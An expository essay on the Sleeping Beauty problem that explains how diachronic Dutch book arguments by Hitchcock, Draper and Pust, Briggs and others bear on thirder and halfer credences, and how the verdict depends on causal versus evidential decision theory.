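# Dutch book arguments in the Sleeping Beauty problem and what betting shows

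## The Sleeping Beauty problem and what a Dutch book tests

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about rational belief. A person wakes up unsure how a fair coin landed and what day it is, and philosophers disagree about how confident she should be that the coin landed heads. Robert Stalnaker gave the puzzle its name after encountering similar cases in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, and game theorists had discussed a version of it by 1997. Most philosophers learned of it from Elga (2000), *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Some philosophers have tried to settle the disagreement with an old test from probability theory. They look for a series of bets that someone with a given degree of belief would accept one by one, but that together are certain to lose her money. Such a series is called a Dutch book, and philosophers have constructed Dutch books against more than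 one answer to the puzzle.

The experiment runs as follows. On Sunday researchers put Beauty to sleep, and they toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep until the experiment is over. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each awakening they give her a drug that erases her memory of it, so a Tuesday awakening feels exactly like a Monday one. Beauty knows all this beforehand. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be? (A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1.)

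Elga begins with two intuitive answers, 1/2 and 1/3. The argument for 1/2 is that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and she should keep it because she knew she would wake up, so waking up gives her no new information. But if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of the awakenings would follow a toss of heads, which suggests 1/3.

The trouble comes from the kind of ignorance Beauty has. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) retells John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens finds a biography of himself. He could learn from it every fact about Lingens, including the aisle where Lingens is standing, and still not know the way out, because he does not know that he is Lingens. A list of possible worlds cannot represent the knowledge he lacks, so philosophers use centred worlds, each of which pairs a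 possible world with a position in it, such as a person at a time. Beauty has two possible worlds to consider and three centred ones: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday.

The usual rule for changing one's beliefs fits centred worlds badly. That rule is conditionalization. On learning E, and nothing stronger, a person should set her new credence in any proposition A equal to her old credence in A given E:

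new Cr(A) = old Cr(A and E) / old Cr(E)

The rule works well for propositions whose truth does not change over time. But suppose somebody is certain it is noon, then looks at the clock and sees that it is 12:01. Her old credence in "It is 12:01" was 0, so the formula would require dividing by zero. Briggs, who takes the example from Christopher Meacham, concludes that even routine beliefs about the time need a further rule. Much of the dispute over Beauty is about what that rule should be.

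### Three answers

Thirders hold that Beauty's credence in heads on waking should be 1/3.

| Thirder | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| On waking | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Once she learns it is Monday | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Elga reaches these numbers in two steps. If Beauty learned on waking that the coin had landed tails, the Monday and Tuesday awakenings would feel the same to her, and the same facts about the world would hold in both, so she should divide her credence equally between them. Her credences in the two tails positions must therefore have been equal before she learned this. Now suppose she learned instead that it was Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they can wait until that evening to toss it. Her credence in heads would then be her credence that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads, which should be 1/2.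 So her credences in heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday were also equal, and since all three credences are equal and sum to 1, each is 1/3.

This answer requires Beauty to change her credence in heads between Sunday and Monday for no obvious reason, since she learns nothing that rules out a possible world. Elga's explanation is that the time has become relevant to her credence. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. Since she cannot tell which day it is, her overall credence is a weighted average of the two.

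Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, finds the same reasoning hard to believe when the numbers grow. If tails brought a million extra awakenings, a thirder would wake with a credence of 1/1,000,002 in heads. Similarly, suppose the evidence supports two theories in physics equally, but one implies a trillion times more observers than the other. Someone who extended the thirder's reasoning from awakenings to observers could conclude, without an experiment to decide between them, that the theory with more observers was about a trillion times likelier. A thirder can reject this extension by treating many people differently from many awakenings of one person, but that does not answer the objection about a million awakenings.

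David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001. He assumed that only new and relevant evidence should change Beauty's credence, and that waking up gives her none.

| Lewisian halfer | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| On waking | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Once she learns it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The second row follows from the first by conditionalization, since 1/2 divided by (1/2 + 1/4) is 2/3. Lewis accepted the odd result that Beauty should then be 2/3 confident in heads even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. For Lewis, "It is Monday" is evidence about the future because Beauty learns that she is not in it. Bostrom objects that if news about where she is in time can bear on the coin, then finding herself inside the experiment, and no longer on Sunday, might bear on it too. Lewis gave no reason why it should not.

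Bostrom also describes a gamble meant to make the second row look absurd. Beauty wakes and learns after an hour that it is the first Monday. She is then offered a bet on ten tosses of a fair coin. If all ten land heads, she wins $1,000 and the experiment ends. Otherwise she loses $100,000 and wakes every day for a million days, remembering nothing each time. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024. Yet the same arithmetic that gave 2/3 gives a Lewisian halfer a credence of about 99.8 percent in ten heads, so she values the gamble at roughly +$798. Bostrom thinks she would be crazy to take it, and it is hard to disagree.

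Double halfers, among them Bostrom and Meacham, keep Lewis's first row and Elga's second.

| Double halfer | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| On waking | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Once she learns it is Monday | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

As Briggs formulates the rule behind this position, Beauty should first set her credences about what the world is like, conditionalizing only on evidence that rules out whole possible worlds, and then divide her credence in each world among the positions she might occupy in it. Learning that it is Monday rules out neither the heads world nor the tails world, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. The credence she had placed in tails-and-Tuesday moves to tails-and-Monday.

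The double halfer position is attractive because it avoids both the armchair physicist and the ruinous gamble. But the double halfer seems to violate conditionalization, which would have taken her from the first row to a credence of 2/3 in heads. Bostrom denies that she violates it. Before the announcement Beauty does not know what day it is, and afterwards she does. He argues that these are different positions in the world, so the "Monday" in her earlier conditional credence is not quite what she later learns. It is debatable whether this saves the rule or tacitly replaces it.

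### Fair prices and sure losses

Each of these positions rests on intuitions that the others reject, so an independent test looks attractive. Betting seems to offer one because a person's credence seems to determine her fair price for a bet. If a ticket pays $1 when the coin lands heads, the fair price for someone whose credence in heads is p is p dollars, because her expected gain at that price is zero: p × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × p. She should then be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If her credence in heads is 1/3, she needs to win $2 for every $1 she risks, so her fair odds are 2 to 1.

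A bettor's fair odds match her credence only if the stake is all she stands to lose. Yamada, in *Beauty, Odds, and Credence*, imagines a government that refunds half of every losing bet. Someone who bets $1 on a fair coin landing heads then risks only 50 cents, so she can accept a prize of 50 cents. Her fair odds have fallen to 1/2 to 1, but her credence in heads is still 1/2. Fair odds can therefore differ from credences when a bet has consequences beyond its own terms. Beauty's bets may have the same problem, because if she bets on heads, tails brings a second awakening and perhaps a second losing bet.

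Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 in heads and also 0.6 in tails. She regards 60 cents as a fair price for a $1 ticket on either outcome, so a bookmaker sells her one of each for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so she collects $1 and loses 20 cents overall however the coin lands. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct one for every way of breaking the basic axioms of probability. Lehman and Kemeny proved the converse in 1955, that if a person's betting prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee her a loss.

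It is less clear why being open to a Dutch book should trouble Beauty. She might never meet a clever bookmaker, and she can always decline to bet. A foolish bookmaker could even take the other side of each bet and give her a sure profit, a symmetry that Alan Hájek has emphasized under the name "Czech book". The possibility of losing money is therefore a weak objection to her credences.

Frank Ramsey, whose essay "Truth and Probability" is the source of the argument, seems to have had a different complaint in mind. He mentioned the cunning bettor only in passing. His main charge was that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". In the example, a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails together are a dollar under another description, yet the woman values the pair at $1.20 and a dollar banknote at $1. On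 this reading, her fault is that she values the same thing in two incompatible ways, whether or not anybody ever exploits her, and the sure loss is a symptom of that fault.

Ramsey's reading assumes that the values of separate bets add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus may be happy to take either of two $2 bets but reasonably refuse to take both. The usual remedy is to stipulate an agent who cares only about money and values each additional dollar equally. Bostrom assumes this about Beauty, and without this or a similar assumption, a Dutch book against her would show very little.

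### Bets at different times

Beauty's credences are meant to change during the week, so the Dutch books that matter for her are mostly diachronic, meaning that the bookmaker offers the bets at different times. The best-known diachronic Dutch book supports conditionalization. David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973.

For example, a dealer draws one card from a pack. A man's credence that it is a heart, given that it is red, is 1/2, but he plans to lower his credence in a heart to 0.3 if he hears that the card is red. Before the dealer announces the colour, the bookmaker sells him a $1 ticket on a heart for 50 cents, refundable if the card is black. The man also bets the bookmaker 10 cents at even money that the card is red. If it is red, the bookmaker then buys a $1 ticket on a heart from him at his new price of 30 cents. The table shows the man's net gains.

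| | Heart | Diamond | Black card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought beforehand | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |
| Side bet on red | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Ticket sold after hearing "red" | −$0.70 | +$0.30 | no bet |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

He considers each bet fair when he makes it. He loses money because he buys at 50 cents something he already plans to sell at 30, and the side bet only spreads that loss to the case in which the card is black.

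The argument proves less than people sometimes think. As Bas van Fraassen pointed out, the bookmaker has to know the man's plan in advance. If the man had no plan and simply changes his mind on hearing "red", the bookmaker can't design bets beforehand to exploit the change. The possible pieces of evidence must also exclude one another and cover every case, as "red" and "black" do.

David Christensen had a more basic doubt. Two people with different credences can jointly lose money to a bookmaker who trades with both, yet nobody calls either of them irrational. He asked why a person's earlier and later selves should be held to a stricter standard. Briggs replies that a person has to reason and plan across time, and cannot do so if her policy for changing her beliefs is a bad one according to her present beliefs. That seems right for the man with the cards, who can see the whole scheme from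 the start.

Van Fraassen used a Dutch book of the same form to defend a further principle, Reflection. It says that a person's current credence in A, on the supposition that she will later have credence r in A, should be r, so she should treat her future self as an expert. Thirders appear to violate Reflection, because on Sunday Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, but if she is a thirder she is certain that it will be 1/3 on Monday. Lewisian halfers face a similar problem if they know that somebody will tell them when it is Monday, because they can foresee that their credence in heads will then be 2/3.

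Elga accepts the clash and counts it against Reflection, even in a version restricted to people who will neither gain information nor suffer any mental mishap in the meantime. When Beauty wakes on Monday, she has had no such mishap, because the researchers have not yet given her the drug. Bostrom does not think this is enough for her to meet the restriction, since on waking she cannot tell whether the drug has already erased her memory of an earlier waking.

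Philosophers doubted Reflection well before the Sleeping Beauty problem appeared. In William Talbott's example, a man eating spaghetti knows that in a year he will have forgotten tonight's dinner and will remember only that he eats spaghetti one night in ten. His future credence that he ate it tonight will be 0.1, but it would be silly for him to adopt that credence while he is eating it. Briggs distinguishes Dutch books that expose incoherence from those that expose self-doubt. A book that exposes incoherence loses the bettor money in every possible world. The book for Reflection loses her money in every world where her beliefs make its bets look fair to her, but the same bets do not lose in certain worlds where her beliefs are different. Briggs says this book exposes self-doubt because the bettor suspects that her future beliefs will not follow properly from her present ones, and sometimes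 she is right to suspect it. So a diachronic book against Beauty does not by itself prove that her credences are wrong.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

A Dutch book also needs an agent who accepts every bet in it, and which bets she accepts depends on how she makes decisions as well as on what she believes. The two main theories of rational choice recommend different decisions in Newcomb's problem. A player faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99 times in 100 put the million in only if the predictor expected the player to take the closed box alone. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what one should expect, given that one performs it. Players who take only the closed box can expect $990,000 and players who take both can expect $11,000,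 so EDT favours the closed box. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause. The player's choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever it contains. Followers of CDT therefore take both and usually leave with less money. They defend this, as Yamada notes, on the ground that their choice did not cause the million to be missing. For most everyday bets the two theories agree. Beauty's bets may be an exception, because accepting a bet on one awakening is strong evidence that she accepts the same bet on the other, although it does not cause her to do so.

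## Hitchcock's Dutch book for one third and the direct replies

The most obvious diachronic Dutch book in the Sleeping Beauty problem seems to work against thirders. A thirder's credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday, and she knows it will be 1/3 on Monday, so a bookmaker can try the trick that worked on the man with the cards. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on heads. On Monday, when her credence in tails is 2/3, she pays $20 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails.

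| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket on heads | +$15 | −$15 |
| Monday ticket on tails | −$20 | +$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Both prices are fair by her credences when she pays them, yet she loses $5 either way.

Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, argues for 1/3 with a diachronic Dutch book, so he has to explain what is wrong with this one. He answers that if the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes again on Tuesday with the same credences and will pay $20 for the same ticket again. If the bookmaker sells it at every awakening, she makes a $10 profit twice, and her total on tails is −15 + 10 + 10 = +$5. She then wins $5 on tails and loses $5 on heads, so the bets are not a Dutch book. To guarantee her loss, the bookmaker has to sell the second ticket on Monday only, which requires knowing what day it is.

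Beauty does not have that knowledge. Hitchcock therefore requires that the way a bookmaker offers bets not draw on information the bettor lacks. We can call this the no-extra-information requirement. Some such rule is clearly necessary, because a bookmaker who had seen the coin could take money from any bettor, whatever her credences. To meet the requirement, Hitchcock has the bookmaker sleep and wake when Beauty does, with the same loss of memory. This bookmaker can't tell one awakening from another, and so has to sell the same ticket at each.

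Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, adds that Beauty might know that the bookmaker sells only on Mondays, in which case she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in tails then drops to 1/2, so the ticket is worth $15 to her and she refuses to pay $20.

Briggs thinks that Hitchcock's rule should apply to the bettor instead of the bookmaker. A bookmaker can deceive somebody without meaning to, so the rule should require that the bettor know how the bets work. Suppose a woman's credence in rain is 1/2, and a seller offers her a $5 ticket that pays $10 if it rains. The seller offers this ticket only when it is not going to rain, and otherwise offers one that pays $10 if it stays dry. She will buy whichever ticket she is offered and lose $5, but only because she does not know how the seller chooses. Similarly, if Beauty expects the bookmaker at every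 awakening and the bookmaker comes only on Monday, she has misunderstood the arrangement. Briggs's version of the rule seems better because it also covers a bookmaker who sleeps through Tuesday by accident.

Halpern, in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, gets the same loss with a bookmaker who hides nothing from Beauty. The bookmaker offers the $20 ticket on tails at every awakening, but it counts only once per experiment. If Beauty accepts it twice, she still pays $20 once and collects $30 once, and they settle at the end. The bookmaker doesn't need to know what day it is, and Beauty loses $5 in total whether the coin lands heads or tails. Briggs treats Halpern's Dutch book as a Monday-only sale, although Halpern's bookmaker offers the ticket at every awakening.

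Halpern considers this ticket fair to anyone whose credence in tails is 2/3. That is doubtful, at least for a thirder who judges each purchase by what it would cause. If she expects to buy the ticket at the other awakening anyway, buying it now gains her little or nothing on tails and costs her $20 on heads, so she should decline. Halpern's more general point holds even if this objection is right. Unlike someone who knows the time, Beauty can't treat "per bet" and "per experiment" as the same thing, and it is not obvious which way of settling her bets is the right test of her credence.

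### The book against halfers

Hitchcock's own book settles every bet separately. On Sunday Beauty pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails. At each awakening she pays $10 for a ticket that pays $20 on heads, which is a fair price if her credence in heads is 1/2.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket on tails | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday ticket on heads | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday ticket on heads | no bet | −$10 |
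| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

The sleeping bookmaker can sell all of these tickets, since the offer is the same at every awakening. Lewisian halfers and double halfers both lose, because they have the same credence in heads on waking. If Beauty hesitates over fair bets, the bookmaker can add a few cents to each payout and still profit. The Dutch book assumes that she follows causal decision theory and so judges each waking bet on its own.

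A thirder is safe from any book of this form. Let the Sunday ticket pay X dollars on heads and each waking ticket pay Y dollars on heads, where a negative number means that Beauty sells the ticket. Her fair prices are X/2 on Sunday and Y/3 on waking, and her totals are:

heads: (X − X/2) + (Y − Y/3) = X/2 + 2Y/3

tails: −X/2 − 2 × Y/3 = −(X/2 + 2Y/3)

Beauty's total if the coin lands heads is always the negative of her total if it lands tails, so the bookmaker can't make both of them losses. Her price for a waking ticket on heads is low enough to allow for the second ticket she will buy if the coin lands tails.

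Beauty can still be made to lose money if she lowers her credence in heads only part of the way from one half to one third. Suppose she wakes with a credence of 0.4 in heads. On Sunday she pays $14 for a ticket that pays $28 on tails, and at each awakening she pays $8 for a ticket that pays $20 on heads. On heads she wakes once and her total is −14 + (20 − 8) = −$2, and on tails she wakes twice and her total is (28 − 14) − 8 − 8 = −$2.

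The same construction works against every waking credence p in heads except 1/3, not just against 1/2. A waking ticket that pays Y on heads costs Beauty pY. Her net gain is (1 − p)Y if the coin lands heads and −2pY over two awakenings if it lands tails, which add up to (1 − 3p)Y. The bookmaker can make this sum negative by selling her tickets if p is above 1/3 or buying them from her if it is below. The Sunday bet then divides the loss evenly between heads and tails, so she loses either way.

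Milano's *Bayesian Beauty* gives a more general account of why thirders are safe from Dutch books. Milano adds to Beauty's three positions a fourth, in which the coin has landed heads, it is Tuesday and Beauty is asleep. Suppose she starts with a credence of 1/4 in each. Learning that she is awake today rules out the fourth position, and conditionalization leaves 1/3 for each of the others. Being awake today had a prior probability of 3/4, so learning it gives her new information. On this account, thirders do conditionalize, and Lewis's diachronic Dutch book works only against people who plan not to.

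But Milano's Lewisian halfers conditionalize too. They give the sleeping position a prior probability of 0, so waking is certain beforehand and teaches them nothing, and they still lose to Hitchcock's book. According to Milano, this is because Lewis's result concerns bets at two times, one before the evidence arrives and one after, whereas Hitchcock's book needs a further bet that Beauty makes only on tails. Conditionalizing would then be necessary for safety but not sufficient. That seems correct, but if conditionalizing doesn't protect halfers, it can't fully explain why thirders are safe. Milano also tentatively suggests that only books with two betting times reveal a person's credences, because a longer one gives Beauty a reason to coordinate her bets.

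### Forgery and Hallucination

In *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Bradley and Leitgeb mainly criticize the use of the extra bet on Tuesday. They accept Hitchcock's arithmetic and agree that Beauty can avoid a Dutch book only by betting as if her credence in heads were 1/3. But they deny that she should therefore have that credence, and describe two cases in which a person's betting odds and credence should differ.

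In the first, Forgery, a bookmaker offers a man a bet that a fair coin has landed heads. If it landed tails, the bet is for real money. If it landed heads, somebody has replaced both men's banknotes with worthless forgeries that neither can detect. The man should refuse the bet at any odds, because he can lose real money but can only win fake money. Yet his credence in heads should still be 1/2, since everything looks the same to him either way. The example needs the forgeries because if the bookmaker instead made no offer when the coin landed heads, an offer would reveal that it had landed tails, and the man's credence in heads would fall along with his odds.

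The Hallucination case is closer to Beauty's situation. If the coin lands tails, a woman receives two real offers of a bet on heads, one after the other. If it lands heads, she receives one real offer and hallucinates another, and she doesn't know which comes first. Her experiences are the same in both cases, so her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. Bradley and Leitgeb divide her credence in each outcome equally between the two offers. The table shows what she gains by accepting an even-money bet with a stake of s.

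| | Credence | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, first real bet | 1/4 | −s |
| Tails, second real bet | 1/4 | −s |
| Heads, real bet | 1/4 | +s |
| Heads, hallucinated bet | 1/4 | 0 |

Her expected gain is (1/4)(−s) + (1/4)(−s) + (1/4)(s) + (1/4)(0) = −s/4, an expected loss of $2.50 on a $10 stake. She should refuse an even-money bet, although she thinks heads and tails are equally likely. To break even, she needs a winning bet to gain her 2s, so her fair odds are 2 to 1, the same as a thirder's.

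Bradley and Leitgeb say only two changes are needed to turn this case into Beauty's. The hallucination becomes a day spent asleep, when again there is no real bet, and the drug stops her from working out which offer she is facing. Her Monday bet on heads is fair at even money, but her Tuesday bet exists only if she will lose it. They conclude that a person's betting odds should match her credence only if she is not uncertain about a bet whose size or existence depends on the outcome. (Yamada's government refund has a similar effect.) If Hitchcock disagrees, they say, he must either defend a credence of 1/3 in Hallucination as well or find some information that Beauty has and the hallucinating woman lacks.

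Thirders can suggest that this information is that the bet in front of Beauty is real, which she knows because she is awake. If the woman in Hallucination learned the same about her bet, she would rule out the last row of the table and assign 1/3 to each of the other three. This is Milano's calculation again. The woman's 2-to-1 odds match her credence in heads given that the bet is real, and Beauty knows that her own bet is real.

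A halfer will answer that Beauty was never going to find herself asleep, so there is no fourth row to cross out. But without that row, the expected gain is no longer −s/4. The halfer assigns credence 1/2 to heads-and-Monday and 1/4 to each of the tails positions, and all three positions contain a real bet. The expected gain from the bet in front of her is therefore (1/2)(s) + (1/4)(−s) + (1/4)(−s) = 0, so the bet is fair, as Hitchcock assumed. Bradley and Leitgeb get a negative result for Beauty by adding the expected loss on the Tuesday bet to the Monday bet. She can count both only if accepting one somehow amounts to accepting the other, and whether she should treat them that way is a question about decision theory.

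Bradley and Leitgeb are right that the only safe betting rate can differ from the bettor's credence, but they have not shown that it does in Beauty's case. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, also find their criticism of Hitchcock unconvincing. A blog post from the same year, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, rejects it on the different ground that a halfer who follows causal decision theory can rationally accept the sure loss.

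### A book without the second awakening

Draper and Pust have serious worries about Hitchcock's argument, and they construct a new book for 1/3 that they think avoids them. As Conitzer describes it, the bookmaker sells Beauty one ticket on Sunday and another on Monday, after she has learned what day it is. A Lewisian halfer's credence in heads is then 2/3. Suppose she pays $15 on Sunday for a ticket that pays $30 on tails, and $20 on Monday for a ticket that pays $30 on heads.

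| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket on tails | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday ticket on heads | +$10 | −$20 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Here the bookmaker has no more information than Beauty, because both know that it is Monday. She can't appeal to Bradley and Leitgeb's condition either, because Monday comes and she is offered the same bet however the coin lands.

The book also works under both evidential and causal decision theory. Briggs explains that once Beauty knows it is Monday, she can be at only one awakening in each possible world. She could not face the same choice at another awakening, so accepting the bet is not evidence that she wins or loses a second one. Evidential and causal decision theorists therefore both calculate an expected gain of (2/3)(10) + (1/3)(−20) = 0 and regard the ticket as fair.

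A Lewisian halfer has no good reply to this book, since on Sunday she can already foresee the whole loss. Thirders seem to violate Reflection too, but Conitzer considers the halfer's violation arguably more serious, because she knows what day it is when her credence is 2/3.

Double halfers escape. After learning that it is Monday their credence in heads is still 1/2, so the second ticket is worth $15 to them and they will not pay $20. Thirders refuse it for the same reason. The book supports 1/3 over the double halfer's position only with the help of a further premise, that Beauty conditionalizes when she learns the day. Let h be her credence in heads on waking, and suppose she divides the rest equally between the two tails positions. Conditionalizing on "It is Monday" then gives her a credence in heads of

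h / (h + (1 − h)/2) = 2h / (1 + h)

which equals 1/2 only if h is 1/3. A double halfer rejects the premise, so the book refutes Lewis's combination of credences without deciding between the other two.

The double halfer's rule, that only evidence excluding whole possible worlds bears on what the world is like, protects her here but causes trouble in an example of Conitzer's. Researchers toss two fair coins and wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coins land. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell the coins or the days apart. If she sees heads, she can exclude only the world in which both coins landed tails, and the rule gives each of the remaining three worlds a credence of 1/3. The coins match in only one of those worlds, so her credence that they match falls from 1/2 to 1/3, while a thirder's stays at 1/2. The same would happen if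 she saw tails.

Conitzer presents this as a violation of Reflection, but it can easily be turned into a sure loss. On Sunday Beauty pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 if the coins match, and at each awakening she pays $10 for a ticket that pays $15 if they differ. If they match, she gains $15 and then loses $10 twice. If they differ, she loses $15 and then gains $5 twice. She loses $5 either way, again assuming that she judges each waking bet on its own. This time she makes two waking bets however the coins land, so she can't blame the loss on a bet she makes only when it will lose. A double halfer could adopt a different rule for such cases, but Conitzer finds that the alternatives also have counterintuitive consequences.

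## Why the verdict depends on causal or evidential decision theory

A halfer loses money to Hitchcock's Dutch book only if she buys the waking tickets, and she might not. Arntzenius (2002) noted in *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty* that her choice depends on her decision theory as well as her credence. He compared her position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off. Draper and Pust later used this point to object to Hitchcock's argument.

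Beauty wakes in the same state on both days, with the same beliefs, desires and way of making decisions. If the coin landed tails, she can therefore be confident that she makes the same choice twice. A halfer who follows EDT takes this into account when the bookmaker offers her the $10 ticket that pays $20 on heads. If she buys it and the coin landed heads, she gains $10. If she buys it and the coin landed tails, she also buys one on the other day and loses $20 in all. Her expected gain is

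(1/2)(10) + (1/2)(−20) = −5

so she declines, and Hitchcock's book fails. She will bet on heads only if a win brings her at least $2 for every $1 she stakes.

A halfer who follows CDT agrees about all of this, but she does not count a loss against today's ticket if buying the ticket does not cause it. Let q be her credence that she buys on the other day, given that the coin landed tails. Then her expected totals from the waking tickets are:

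buying now: (1/2)(10) + (1/2)(−10 − 10q) = −5q

declining now: (1/2)(0) + (1/2)(−10q) = −5q

The other day's loss appears in both lines and cancels, so buying the ticket is worth 0 to her whatever q is. If the bookmaker adds a few cents to the payouts, she buys, even if she is certain that she buys on both days and expects to end up almost $5 poorer.

### A book against thirders, and who is safe

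Halfers can escape Hitchcock's book by following EDT, but Briggs constructs a book against thirders who follow EDT. On Sunday Beauty pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on heads, and at each awakening she pays $20 for a ticket that pays $25 on tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket on heads | +$15 | −$15 |
| Monday ticket on tails | −$20 | +$5 |
| Tuesday ticket on tails | no bet | +$5 |
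| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

The bookmaker sells the same ticket at every awakening and needs no extra information. A thirder who follows EDT expects to win twice if the coin landed tails, so she values the waking ticket at (1/3)(−20) + (2/3)(10) = 0. If the bookmaker adds a small amount ε to each payout, its value rises to (5/3)ε and she buys. A thirder who follows CDT counts only the win in front of her. For her the ticket is worth (1/3)(−20) + (2/3)(5), a loss of about $3.33, and she declines. (Briggs's thesis prints slightly different values for some of these sums, but the corrections do not change who buys.)

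There are now four kinds of bettor. The table gives the odds at which each is willing to bet on heads at every awakening.

| | Fair odds on heads | Book that exploits her |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder who follows CDT | 2 to 1 | neither |
| Halfer who follows EDT | 2 to 1 | neither |
| Halfer who follows CDT | 1 to 1 | Hitchcock's |
| Thirder who follows EDT | 4 to 1 | Briggs's |

Briggs proves a more general result, that thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are safe from every Dutch book of this kind. Both bet at what Briggs calls thirder odds. A person bets at thirder odds if she accepts a bet exactly when

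Σ P(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0

where the sum runs over the possible worlds W. P(W) is the credence she gives W when she leaves aside where in it she might be, N(W) is the number of awakenings in W, and X(W) is what one bet gains her there. In Beauty's case, P is 1/2 for both heads and tails, and N is 1 for heads and 2 for tails.

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains why a thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT agree about bets. The thirder multiplies her credence in each world by the number of awakenings there and counts the payoff of a single bet. The halfer leaves her credence unchanged and multiplies the payoff by the number of awakenings. Both calculations therefore include that number once. A halfer who follows CDT leaves it out, and a thirder who follows EDT includes it twice.

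The sum above also shows why thirder odds are safe. It is the expected total gain, calculated before the experiment starts, from accepting the bet at every awakening. Call this the plan's Sunday value. If every bet in a plan has a positive Sunday value, so does the whole plan. A plan that lost money on both heads and tails would have a negative Sunday value, so a plan made up only of bets with positive Sunday values cannot be a Dutch book. In Hitchcock's book the waking tickets have a Sunday value of (1/2)(10) + (1/2)(−20) = −$5, and in Briggs's it is (1/2)(−20) + (1/2)(10) = −$5. The Sunday ticket has a Sunday value of 0 in both.

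The theorem assumes that Beauty is certain she bets the same way at all awakenings she cannot tell apart. It also assumes that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin and causes no gain or loss beyond the bet's stated payoff. Her credences about what the world is like must be coherent, and she must update them by conditionalization. Briggs also tacitly assumes that she has the same information at every awakening, an assumption that Conitzer exploits. The halfers in the theorem are double halfers, because a Lewisian halfer who follows EDT still loses to Draper and Pust's book once she learns that it is Monday.

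Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. The Dutch books therefore test combinations of a credence and a decision theory. Causal thirders and evidential halfers both avoid the Dutch books, and they accept exactly the same bets, so nobody could discover Beauty's credence by watching her bet at thirder odds.

The same split appears when credences are judged by their accuracy. The Brier score measures a credence's inaccuracy as its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. If Beauty wakes with credence p in heads and adds up the inaccuracy over all her awakenings, she expects a total of (1/2)(1 − p)² + (1/2)(2p²), which is smallest when p is 1/3. If she instead averages over the awakenings in each world, the factor of 2 disappears and the best credence is 1/2. Briggs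 matches the total with CDT, because being inaccurate on one day does not cause Beauty to be inaccurate on the other, and the average with EDT. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, finds the same split but defends the average on other grounds, arguing that if the total were the right measure, someone undecided between two physical theories should grow steadily more confident in the one on which she keeps splitting into copies, even without relevant new evidence. This defense may still depend on decision theory, since Schwarz allows in a blog post about Beauty's credence after the experiment, *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, that the choice of a plan for changing one's credences might need to be assessed by EDT or CDT.

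### Yamada's case for double halfing

Yamada thinks the betting considerations do favour one credence. The argument starts from two sets of odds that everyone should accept, whatever they believe about Beauty's credence. The fair odds for a bet on heads at each awakening are 2 to 1. Over many repetitions, Beauty wins once in about half the weeks and loses her $1 stake twice in the other half, so she breaks even only if a win gains her $2. Hitchcock's Dutch book supports the same odds, since any others expose her to a sure loss. If the bookmaker offers the bet only after she learns that it is Monday, the fair odds are 1 to 1. A similar count of wins and losses supports this, as does Draper and Pust's Dutch book.

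Yamada then asks whether each position can derive these odds from its own credences. One method is to count everything Beauty could win or lose during the week. A thirder is twice as confident in tails, which would lose her $2 over the week, as in heads, which would win her the bet. She should therefore demand $4 for a win. Another method is to count only what the present bet causes, which gives her odds of 2 to 1.

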